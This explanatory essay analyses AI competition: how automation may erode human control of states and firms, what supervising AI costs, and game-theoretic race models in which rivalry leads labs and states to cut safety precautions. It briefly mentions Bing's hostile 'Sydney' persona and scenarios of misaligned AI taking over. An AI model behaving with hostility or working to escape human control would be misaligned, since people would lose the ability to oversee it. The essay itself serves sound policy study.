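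Expecting automation can also change where people invest. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and workers will invest less in skills that AI may soon make worthless, and that the money will go into AI instead. This shift makes automation more likely, and it could begin well before AI can do the jobs.

Use also produces data. Users' requests and corrections can show developers where a model fails, and text written by AI ends up in the training data for later models. One example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and models from other companies later slipped easily into the same character. This shows that use can affect how later models behave, but not that it makes them more capable.

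The strongest link may be AI that does AI research, which Amodei gave as the main reason for faster progress in 2026. Microsoft reports that developers around the world uploaded code changes 78 percent more often in early 2026 than a year before, and credits AI coding tools. AI laboratories can use the same tools to build their next models. But this link depends mainly on a few laboratories. If a country's hospitals and tax offices stopped using AI, research would slow only to the extent that the laboratories lost the revenue and data those users provide.

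Rapid adoption in one country therefore probably speeds up AI development somewhat, and more so if the country is large and pays for the leading models. The size of the effect is unknown, partly because users and researchers compete for the same chips.

### Does handing over control bring a lasting advantage?

B can keep people in charge if A's advantage stays small. Suppose the two countries are equally rich and only A hands over control. If doing so makes A 10 percent richer just once, and both countries then grow at the same rate, A will still be 10 percent richer in twenty years, which B might well accept. But if handing over control raises A's growth from 3 to 5 percent a year while B stays at 3, A will be 47 percent richer after twenty years and more than twice as rich after forty. B will find that gap hard to ignore if A is hostile.

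The gap could keep growing because, unlike human workers, AI workers can be copied for the price of the computing power and can work day and night. If they also invent things, the gains could compound. But rivals learn from each other, which could narrow the gap. In a 2026 column on the AI race, the economist Kenneth Rogoff observes that China has repeatedly copied or stolen American breakthroughs. He argues that if it can go on doing so, a permanent race is a recipe for disaster.

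Copying shortens A's lead, but it doesn't help B keep its people in charge. If A's advantage comes from removing people from control, B can catch up only by doing the same. The pressure on all countries to do this could be permanent even if each country's lead is brief.

It is somewhat reassuring that countries with short working weeks and generous pensions have survived. They could do so because a state doesn't have to be the strongest to trade and live well, and because conquest has become rare. Research cited by Kulveit and colleagues is less encouraging. MacInnes and co-authors (2024) write that under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." The political scientist Allan Dafoe similarly argues that states can make uncompetitive choices for a while, but that economic and military competition limits what survives in the long run.

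The pressure to hand over control is therefore likely to be uneven. It should be strongest in the armed forces, where falling behind could mean losing a war, and fairly weak in schools or courts. A country could perhaps automate its air defences and keep human judges. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that when people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to defend their influence in others.

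### Can people stay in charge at little cost?

A tax office that handled 10 million returns a year would need about 1,000 full-time staff if an official spent ten minutes checking each of the AI's decisions. It would need only about ten if officials checked one return in a hundred. Checking this smaller share would keep nearly all of the savings, and it would still catch common errors and let people change the rules.

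But supervising AI would not preserve the influence people have because they are needed. Ten reviewers probably could not stop an unjust tax by refusing to cooperate, as a thousand tax officials probably could. Supervision may be cheap in much of government, but keeping the state dependent on its people means paying them to do work that AI could do. In some settings, even supervision is a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues think that companies with strict human oversight would probably lose to companies without it, because AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. The same would apply in combat, where seconds can matter.

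Governments could require that humans make critical decisions, limit what AI may own, or tax AI and use the money to subsidise human work. Kulveit and colleagues propose all of these, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it, and a rule in one country doesn't reduce the pressure from other countries.

### How fast could it happen?

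Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that use lags far behind invention where safety matters.

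If they are right, a government that buys excellent AI will gain little until it has reorganised its ministries. Rivals would have time to see what worked and what went wrong before deciding whether to follow. This is a good reason to doubt that a country that kept people in charge would fall far behind within a few years.

This argument is a weaker reply to Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario doesn't depend on a sudden jump and could take decades. New organisations may also avoid the delay, since a company that starts out with AI managers has no old procedures to reform. Kapoor and colleagues are also open to removing some bottlenecks. They ask whether drug testing could be made faster, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. Each of these reforms might be sensible and still remove a point at which people had a say.

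Kapoor and colleagues also take the automation of AI research seriously, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Agents could still speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with better models, and papers that satisfied the reviewers would count against the researchers' view.

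Evidence about organisations would answer them more directly. If banks, ministries or armies that stopped asking people for approval consistently did better than similar ones that did not, and the others then copied them, the bottlenecks would seem to delay the handover of control rather than prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that include AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and its role in courts, policymaking and security forces. A country could score high on all of these even if few of its citizens used chatbots.

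## Why would a rival's progress lead to weaker safety measures?

Competition could also make AI more dangerous while people are still firmly in charge of it. Safety measures take time, so a laboratory that spends three months testing a model releases it three months later. If its closest rival is six months behind, it can still release first, but if the rival is only one month behind and coming second would be a disaster for the company, it has a strong reason to cut the testing short. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice*, and later researchers have extended and disputed the model.

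### The basic model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which it cannot change, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions make no difference because those teams never switch on their own AIs.

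A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing to a rival. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. (Armstrong and colleagues leave out higher values, at which a team would prefer the disaster.)

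Now let every team know every other team's capability, and let the leader be ahead of the follower by Δ. The leader wants to be safe, since its payoff from winning is s, but every precaution lowers its score. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets s × (1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if

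s − Δ > s × (1 − e), or more simply s > Δ / e

The leader can prevent this by setting its safety level at Δ / e, or at 1 if its lead is larger than e.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If it chose 0.7, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5 and get a payoff of about 0.5, which beats the 0.42 it would get by staying behind. When the leader chooses 0.5, the follower gets 0.3 either way and has no reason to overtake. At an enmity of 1, a leader with the same lead chooses a safety level of only 0.2. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.4 cuts the risk of disaster from 80 to 50 percent without any change in technology.

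In this model, a follower's progress raises the risk because the leader cuts precautions as its lead shrinks. If the follower halves the lead to 0.1 while enmity stays at 0.4, the leader's safety level falls to 0.25 and the risk rises from 50 to 75 percent. Progress by the leader lowers the risk, and if its lead grows to 0.4 instead, it can be completely safe.

These percentages aren't forecasts, and the model is probably more useful for identifying what makes a race more dangerous than for estimating the danger of a real one. A lead of 0.2 means that the follower would have to give up an extra 0.2 of safety to draw level, and nobody knows how to convert months of lead into that unit. The model also doesn't let a team decide that the AI is not worth building, although a leader facing an 80 percent chance of killing everyone would presumably at least consider stopping. In some later models,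 a high enough risk does make countries pause.

### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues assign each team a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but teams can win by cutting corners when µ is small, and they take no precautions at all when it is close to 0.

With n teams, the average gap between the best two is µ / (n + 1). Going from two teams to five halves the leader's average lead, from a third of µ to a sixth. If all teams know each other's capabilities, adding teams always increases the risk.

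The results are different if the teams know less. A team that knows neither its own capability nor the others' expects to win one race in n. Lowering its safety level slightly makes it slightly more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster in the races it would have won anyway. These two effects balance at a safety level of µ / (e × n), again with a maximum of 1. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x / (e × (n − 1) + 1), so strong teams, which expect to win, take fewer risks than weaker ones.

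The formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race in their model is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on how widely capabilities range (µ) and on the enmity between teams (e). If teams know only their own, a dangerous AI results only when the winner is weak, which means that every team must be weak. That is unlikely when capabilities vary a lot. If teams know everyone's capability, danger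 only requires the top two to be close in capability, which happens much more often.

Extra teams reduce the risk in one case. If each team knows only its own capability, µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the real situation was fairly close to total ignorance, because organisations knew their own resources but not how hard powerful AI would be to build. This is much less true in late 2026. Competitors still can't see each other's unreleased models, but public tests show them roughly where they stand. In every row of the table, the race is more dangerous with that knowledge than without it.

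### What happens when luck matters

The team with the highest score always wins in Armstrong's model, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states race to build and use a dangerous military technology, and a state whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

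Here exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness, which measures how reliably a better score leads to victory. If d is 0.2, the state with the better score wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6, and practically always when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the states behave exactly as Armstrong's formula predicts.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, and that states that don't know their own capability are never more reckless than states that do. They also find that, unless the race is highly decisive, there is less risk when both states know both capabilities than when each knows only its own. They therefore disagree with the idea that it is generally bad for rivals to know about each other's capabilities.

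If two states know they are equally capable and the better score always wins, the smallest cut in safety turns an even contest into a certain victory, so each keeps cutting further than the other. If luck plays a large part, the same cut improves a state's odds only slightly and is hardly worth the danger. Luck has less effect on a state that doesn't know its rival's capability, because a small cut could never guarantee it victory. Luck also doesn't remove the main benefit of knowing a rival's capability, which is that states that discover they are far apart have little reason to hurry.

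In one example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous condition once m exceeds about 6. But the difference can be small. With those values, Armstrong's formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 49 percent in both conditions. The difference is larger when capabilities vary more, as in the third row of the table.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The Soviet satellite Sputnik illustrates the opposite danger, that of knowing a rival is close. Its launch in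 October 1957 publicly proved that the race was close, and the Americans rushed to launch their own satellite within four months. These cases don't test the model, because the researchers picked each one to illustrate a particular combination of gap and secrecy.

Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers are still searching for an approach that works. AI in 2026 seems closer to the first case, since companies mostly build on models they already have. If so, Armstrong's warning about too much knowledge may still apply.

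### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

One might expect a sufficiently terrible danger to slow everyone down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not. Two countries are each able to deploy an AI worth V. The first to do so pays a cost I and gets the benefits, except for a share S that goes to the other country. The AI is safe with probability π. If it isn't, each country suffers a loss of D, whichever of them deployed it. The expected payoffs are

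going first: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

going second: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π) × D, appears in both lines. Subtracting the second from the first removes it and leaves (1 − 2S) × π × V − I. A country prefers to go first whenever this is positive, no matter how large D is.

For example, suppose V is 20, I is 8, π is 0.8 and D is 100, and the winner takes everything, so S is 0. The country that goes first has an expected payoff of −12, and the other has −20. Both would be better off if neither deployed the AI, but going first is still 8 points better than going second. If D is 1,000, the payoffs are −192 and −200, and the difference is still 8.

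Tan's "suicide region" is the range of V in which a country deploys its AI to avoid coming second, even though it expects to lose by doing so. In the example, it runs from 10 to 35 when D is 100, and from 10 to 260 when D is 1,000. The region grows because a worse disaster makes deployment harmful at more values of V but doesn't weaken the incentive to deploy.

Hurrying also weakens safety in this model, because π rises with the time spent on safety research. If that research reduces the remaining danger at a continuous rate of 10 percent per month, π reaches 70 percent after a year but only 45 percent after six months. A country that moves after six months instead of a year to beat its rival therefore lowers π by about 25 percentage points.

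A country can ignore the disaster when deciding whether to wait only if waiting doesn't change the chance that it happens. For that to be true, the other country must be certain to deploy its AI anyway, just as soon and just as dangerously. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike may well survive because its opponent doesn't strike either. In that case, the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason to wait.

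Even a small departure from this assumption can make the size of the disaster affect the decision again. In the example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that if one country holds back, the other will too, leaving both with 0. Holding back then avoids a tenth of the expected loss. When D is 100, that is worth 2 points, less than the 8 points gained by going first. When D is 1,000, it is worth 20 points, so the country should wait, and even a chance of just over 4 percent would be enough. Tan's result is therefore most sensitive to this assumption when the disaster is enormous, the case that matters most for existential risk. The result would also weaken if the other country, no longer afraid of losing, used the extra time for safety research.

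The size of the disaster matters again if one country thinks its AI is safer than its rival's. Tan shows that this belief adds D × (own π − rival's π) to the value of going first. If a government puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 75 percent, the extra incentive is 5 points when D is 100 and 50 points when D is 1,000. The people who worry most about the danger may therefore be in the greatest hurry to go first. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who each run an AI company and can't all be right about being the safest. But under the same formula, a country that thinks its AI is less safe than its rival's has a strong reason to let the rival go first.

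*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds, in its model, that companies may race to build an AI they expect to be worse than having no AI, once the market is larger than a critical size. If either model is roughly right, racing is not evidence that companies and governments think the benefits outweigh the danger.

### Hidden progress

Whether a rival holds back depends partly on whether it can see that others have. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that keep improving a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. The danger ends when both have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and the risk eventually outweighs the gain from further progress, both stop by a predictable point. One company can safely stop first because it knows the other will see this and follow.

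If news that one company has stopped takes time to reach its rival, the company that stopped falls behind while the rival carries on, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, neither company gains by stopping alone, and both may race until disaster strikes. In the paper's numerical example, the news would have to take, on average, more than 15 times as long to arrive as the disaster.

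Distrust can do more damage than delayed news. Each company may suspect that its rival would never stop. With the same numbers, and with news taking twice as long to arrive as disaster does on average, the companies are certain to race to disaster if each thinks the other is less than about 9 percent likely to be willing to stop. That is very deep distrust, but the threshold depends on numbers chosen for illustration.

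When trust is low, faster news about a rival can make it harder for companies to stop together. Each company loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that better monitoring can therefore first break an agreement to stop at the same time. It can make stopping first worthwhile for one company only once news travels fast enough.

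A later model lets companies slow down and speed up again, and separates what they have built from what they have released. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and the companies avoid all risk if their AI advances no faster than that. The trouble is that each sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some time after building it. A company could secretly race during this lag. By the time its rival noticed, its lead would be

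lag × (1 − g)

where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of AI development. If g is one half and models stay hidden for six months, the cheating company gains a lead worth three months of work at full speed. The rival can respond by racing too, but it can't undo that lead.

If the lag is short enough, the companies can still keep to the safe speed when the risk is in a middle range. At lower risks they race even if they can see each other, and at higher risks the danger alone is enough to restrain them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by placing independent evaluators inside the companies to report on models before release.

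This differs from Armstrong's warning about information because competitors in the two models can use information differently. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and can't react to each other, so they can use information only to work out whether cutting corners would benefit them. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to a rival's move, so information also makes cheating less attractive. Being able to check whether a rival is keeping to a limit might therefore be safer for governments than knowing exactly how far ahead or behind it is. In practice, though, the same inspection would often reveal both.

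### From building AI to adopting it

Armstrong's model could describe any competition in which arriving first brings a large advantage and precautions slow competitors down, not just the race to build AI. Some adoption of AI fits that description, particularly in the armed forces. An air force may well test an autonomous weapon for less time if a hostile neighbour is about to field one. But a health service loses very little if another country's hospitals are the first to let AI read scans. Its enmity is close to 0, so the formula gives complete safety for almost any lead.

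The model also applies to adoption only if using AI is dangerous in itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closer to assuming this, because in their model any disaster happens when a state uses the technology. However, in the basic version of their model only the winner of the race uses it, whereas any number of countries can adopt AI at once.

They also consider a version in which both states' precautions affect the risk, which resembles adoption more closely. In the two-team race in the first row of the table, where neither team knows its own or the other's capability, the risk rises from 50 to 75 percent if both states' precautions count equally. Each state takes fewer precautions because they slow it down as much as before but reduce only half of the danger. This suggests that safety could suffer more in a race to adopt AI than in a race to build it, as long as the countries are competing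 for something.

Tan's result applies less well to adoption, even though it is about deploying AI. It fits a single event that someone else will cause if you don't, such as switching on a system that settles the contest for good. With adoption, each country usually adds its own risk. In the earlier example, country A's adoption adds 2 points of risk whatever country B does. A can avoid those 2 points by holding back, so it still counts them when deciding whether to adopt, and leaves out only the 2 points that come from B.

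The two models by Fudenberg and Koh differ on whether adopting AI adds to the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes "from developing the technology, not from using it", so a country could adopt an existing AI as widely as it liked without adding any risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends on the AI that companies have deployed and lasts until safety research catches up. The problem of hidden progress might therefore extend to adoption, though it would vary a lot between sectors. A government would struggle to hide that AI runs its tax offices and hospitals, but it could hide for years how much its armed forces rely on AI, and its rivals might assume the worst.

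## How much risk does competition add?

Competition can push AI companies to hurry. To find out how much danger this adds, one has to compare a race with what the same companies would do if they could agree on a speed. Gan makes this comparison for three companies. In the main scenario, a race carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and a common limit binding all three would cut this to 6 percent. Competition therefore accounts for 69 percentage points. Much of that figure depends on Gan's assumptions, and it is much smaller under milder ones.

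### The scenario

The race begins when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning, and it ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company puts half of its compute into research on stronger AI and 5 percent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. With compute divided this way, the race takes 18 months. Progress accelerates because better AI helps with the research. The first half of the distance takes 15 months, while the second half takes 3 months and accounts for three quarters of the danger.

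Half of the danger comes from having powerful models in use, and half from moving to stronger ones. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later stage by 64 percent, so a company that takes longer to reach a stage is better prepared for it. But it also spends more months with dangerous models before getting there. If safety research did not reduce the hazard, delay would only add exposure, and in this model even a common rule would not slow the companies down.

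Several of the numbers come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It gives the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies "for the sake of example", and says its authors are highly uncertain about how fast and how dangerous this period would be. It also offers a guess that a legal limit on risk, enforced with the help of independent assessors, would lower the 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan uses that guess to work out how much a month of safety research helps.

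### When is another month worth it?

Gan defines "the value of a month" as the fall in cumulative hazard from finishing one month later. At racing speed it is 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month. Cumulative hazard over the whole race is 1.39, which corresponds to the 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three companies took one month longer, it would fall to about 1.30, and the chance of catastrophe to about 73 percent. The value of a month shrinks as the companies slow down, because safety research has already removed much of the danger. At some point the companies no longer consider another month's delay worthwhile, and Gan calls that point the hurdle.

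Under a common rule, all three companies finish together, so waiting costs them only the delay in their profits. Gan assumes that each month of delay makes those profits worth 0.25 percent less, or about 3 percent a year. The companies do best to keep slowing down until the value of another month has fallen to 0.25 percent.

If one company waits and the others don't, the total hazard falls by only a third as much as if they all waited, but that company still bears the full loss from its own delay. A company deciding alone therefore waits only if a third of the value of a month is more than 0.25 percent, which means the month must be worth more than 0.75 percent. The difference between the 0.25 and 0.75 percent thresholds is the hazard externality.

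The hurdle rises much further if arriving early also helps a company win commercial leadership. Suppose each company's ordinary business is worth 1 and leadership adds 3. Three evenly matched companies each have a one-in-three chance of winning, so each has an expected value of 2. A month's head start raises a company's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth about 0.05, or 2.5 percent of its expected value. Adding the 0.25 percent from earlier profits gives 2.75 percent for each month saved. Since the company counts only a third of the hazard, its hurdle is three times this, or about 8.3 percent a month.

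For any number of companies N, the formula is

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), κ (0.075) measures how strongly a head start improves a company's odds, and π (one half in this example) is the prize's share of everything the companies have at stake. The table shows the effect of removing the prize for speed, the hazard externality, or both. Gan's formula for arrival dates gives the 37 months in the second row.

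| What drives the companies | Hurdle per month | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize for speed and hazard externality | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize for speed only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

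The common rule comes close to a ban on capability research. It has to be that strict because Gan assumes compute doubles every six months, so even a small share soon supports a lot of research. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of the race by only four months. A government might not accept a delay of more than four years. If the rule could add at most twelve months, the best version would use 7.7 percent of compute for research and leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe, removing 28 of the 69 points.

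Gan chooses even the strict rule to maximise the companies' joint profits, leaving out what customers gain from AI and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. A rule that counted those gains and losses could be stricter or looser, depending on how one weighs them.

Impatience raises the hurdle much more under the common rule than in the race. If r doubled to 0.5 percent, the common rule's hurdle would double too, while the racing hurdle would rise only from about 8.3 to 9 percent. This might matter because, according to research by Growiec and Prettner that Tan cites, people become more impatient as existential risk rises and invest less in reducing it.

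### Is the prize or the externality to blame?

The share of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule that the prize for speed explains depends on whether the prize is removed before or after the hazard externality. Removing the prize first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is about 91 percent of the gap. If the hazard externality is removed first, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the prize afterwards accounts for only the last 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap.

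The two answers differ because the externality multiplies the effect of the prize. A company that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if every gain from speed were three times as large. With a prize, this raises the hurdle from 2.75 to 8.3 percent; without one, it rises from 0.25 to only 0.75 percent. Most of the danger arises only when both forces are present, so it is attributed to whichever one is removed first. Averaged over the two orders of removal, the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the gap.

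The split has limited importance for policy because, in this scenario, removing either force prevents more than half of the risk that competition adds. A government that could address only one of them could still prevent much of that risk.

### If the danger is smaller

Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. This figure is the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over before 2100. Two values in the table, 10 and 8 percent, are calculated from Gan's reported shares of the gap.

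| | Main scenario | Milder scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 75% | 25% |
| Race without the prize for speed | 12% | 10% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 33% | 8% |
| Common rule | 6% | 4% |

Competition now adds 21 percentage points instead of 69. The prize accounts for 69 percent of this gap if removed first and 20 percent if removed second, an average of 44 percent. The hazard externality now accounts for the larger share.

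This happens because Gan infers the size of the prize instead of measuring it. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their compute into research, then calculates how much a head start must matter to make them do so. When the danger is smaller, a month of delay is worth only 1.7 percent, so a small prize is enough to make companies refuse it. Below a danger of about 12 percent, impatience and the externality are enough by themselves, and no prize in the model can explain that share.

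How much risk competition adds depends heavily on how dangerous powerful AI is to begin with. At a danger of 5 percent, a common rule would hardly change anything. Scaling down Gan's figures suggests that it would lengthen the period from 18 to about 22 months and lower the risk from 5 to about 4 percent. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, as Gan notes, although the estimate for a full-speed race should be higher than one that also covers slower paths. Someone who is sceptical about the danger can therefore agree that the reasoning about incentives is sound without accepting the 69 points.

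The method also assumes that the companies believe in the danger. If their leaders privately put the risk at 2 percent, they may be racing because they see little reason not to. Anyone using the model would then wrongly attribute the effects of this optimism to a prize. Taking away the prize would slow the companies much less than the table indicates, while convincing evidence of danger might slow them more.

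Some other assumptions, such as the length of the race, matter less. If the race takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, a common rule still cuts the risk from 75 to 4 percent. The value of a head start matters more. If it were half as valuable, the companies would spend 8 percent of compute on research and face a 49 percent risk. If it were twice as valuable, they would spend as much as they could and face an 81 percent risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues found much the same pattern in races between states.

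### More competitors

In Gan's model, two companies race less hard than three. Their hurdle is 5 percent a month, they put 11 percent of their compute into research, and the risk is 53 percent. With four companies, the hurdle is 10.6 percent a month, research gets 95 percent of compute, which is the most the model allows, and the risk reaches 81 percent. Each added company gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and one more company whose losses they ignore, even though it shares the danger.

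These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many companies there are. If each company instead adds its own fixed amount, then with more than three companies, each might slow down a little, but more companies would be creating danger. Total risk still rises with each added company in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five companies.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In Gan's model, a new company brings its own compute, so the industry grows. In theirs, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, so each company's share shrinks as more companies enter. Each company divides its share between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed, which makes the resulting AI more likely to cause a catastrophe. One explanation is that a company benefits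 from its own safety work mainly if it wins. If it expects to win one race in five instead of one in two, safety work seems less worthwhile, and speed seems like the way to improve its chances.

Above the model's critical market size, companies race even though they expect the race to leave them worse off, for much the same reason as Tan's countries. Co-author Wioletta Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In this model, though, whether a company faces this situation can depend on the number of competitors.

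The same threshold determines whether giving companies more resources is dangerous. More resources for each company always bring the AI sooner. With few competitors, they can also make it safer, because each company can put more into both speed and safety. In a crowded market, they make it less safe. A limit on chips would therefore always delay the AI, but with only two or three companies, it might also leave them with fewer resources for safety. Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

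An extra competitor isn't always harmful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public AI project can improve matters if it puts safety ahead of speed, partly because private companies respond by becoming more careful. Reducing the number of companies would also concentrate power, a drawback that Gan's model leaves out.

### What if everyone published everything?

Gan finds that if every company published all its findings about making AI more capable, immediately and in full, the companies would slow down as much as they would under a common rule, without any limits on their research. All three would work from the same state of the art, so none could get ahead and there would be no prize for speed.

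The hazard externality would disappear too. If one of three companies does less research, it holds back the shared state of the art and everybody finishes later, but the delay is a third of what it would be if all three slowed down equally. The company gives up a third as much and gets a third of the reduction in hazard. Because both shrink by the same proportion, it is willing to wait whenever the value of a month is above 0.25 percent, as it would be under a common rule.

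In practice, publication would fall well short of this. A company that published after six months would keep a six-month head start, and part of its research would probably stay private. Companies abroad could use the findings without publishing their own. The calculation also leaves out the danger of misuse, because Gan interprets catastrophe as AI pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Publishing every advance would give criminals and hostile governments the same knowledge, which could make engineered pandemics and cyberattacks more likely even if the race slowed down.

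A narrower version seems more practical. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies set aside some of their compute for safety research and publish nearly all of the results. Inspectors can't easily tell safety research from capability research. But a company that used this compute to make its AI more capable would have little reason to cheat, because it would be paying for all of the compute and sharing the benefit with its competitors.

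### Why safer technology can mean faster racing

Better safety research lowers the risk in Gan's model, but it also leads companies to race faster, which cancels part of the improvement. If each month of safety research became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But with less danger left to remove, another month of delay brings less benefit, so the companies raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent. The risk ends up at 66 percent, so faster racing cancels about a quarter of the improvement. For larger improvements, it cancels up to about a third.

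Requiring more safety work has a similar effect. If every company had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety instead of 5, racing companies would put all the rest into capability research and leave none for serving customers. The risk would still be 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited their speed. Safety audits, such as those six AI and chip companies accepted in the White House Accord of September 2026, have this limitation if they let each company choose its speed.

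Less productive safety research also speeds up the race. If it worked only three quarters as well as Gan assumes, waiting would achieve too little to be worthwhile, so the companies would race as fast as the model allows and the risk would be 89 percent.

In Gan's model, the companies never cancel the whole benefit of better safety research. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, show how a safety improvement could leave everyone worse off. In their model, two states compete to be the first to use a new technology, and one starts ahead. In each round, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Waiting may let it learn more, and a state that has completely mastered the technology can use it without danger. The most powerful version gives the best chance of winning but is also the most likely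 to cause a disaster for both.

In one example, the two states are only mildly hostile, and losing is 30 percent as bad as a disaster. The weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state tries it. The danger of the most powerful version varies across the table, and the last column follows from the model's rules.

| Danger of the most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
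|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the other waits; if they draw level, both use the most powerful one | 9% |
| 16% | Both always use the most powerful version | 17% |
| 8% | Both always use the most powerful version | 9% |

Reducing the risk of the most powerful version from 22 to 16 percent makes a disaster four times as likely, because the states are too frightened to use it at 22 percent but not at 16. Once they use it all the time, any further safety improvement makes a disaster less likely, because they can't respond by using it more.

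Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It is a bigger problem between states that are only mildly hostile. Bitter enemies would use the dangerous version anyway, so even a small safety improvement is more likely to reduce the risk between them. The pattern also depends on the states having a fairly good alternative available. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back a small safety advance until it has become a large one, or work on making a weaker version safer so that states prefer it. They mention autonomous weapons as a possible case, since partial progress on safety might persuade governments to field weapons that are still quite dangerous.

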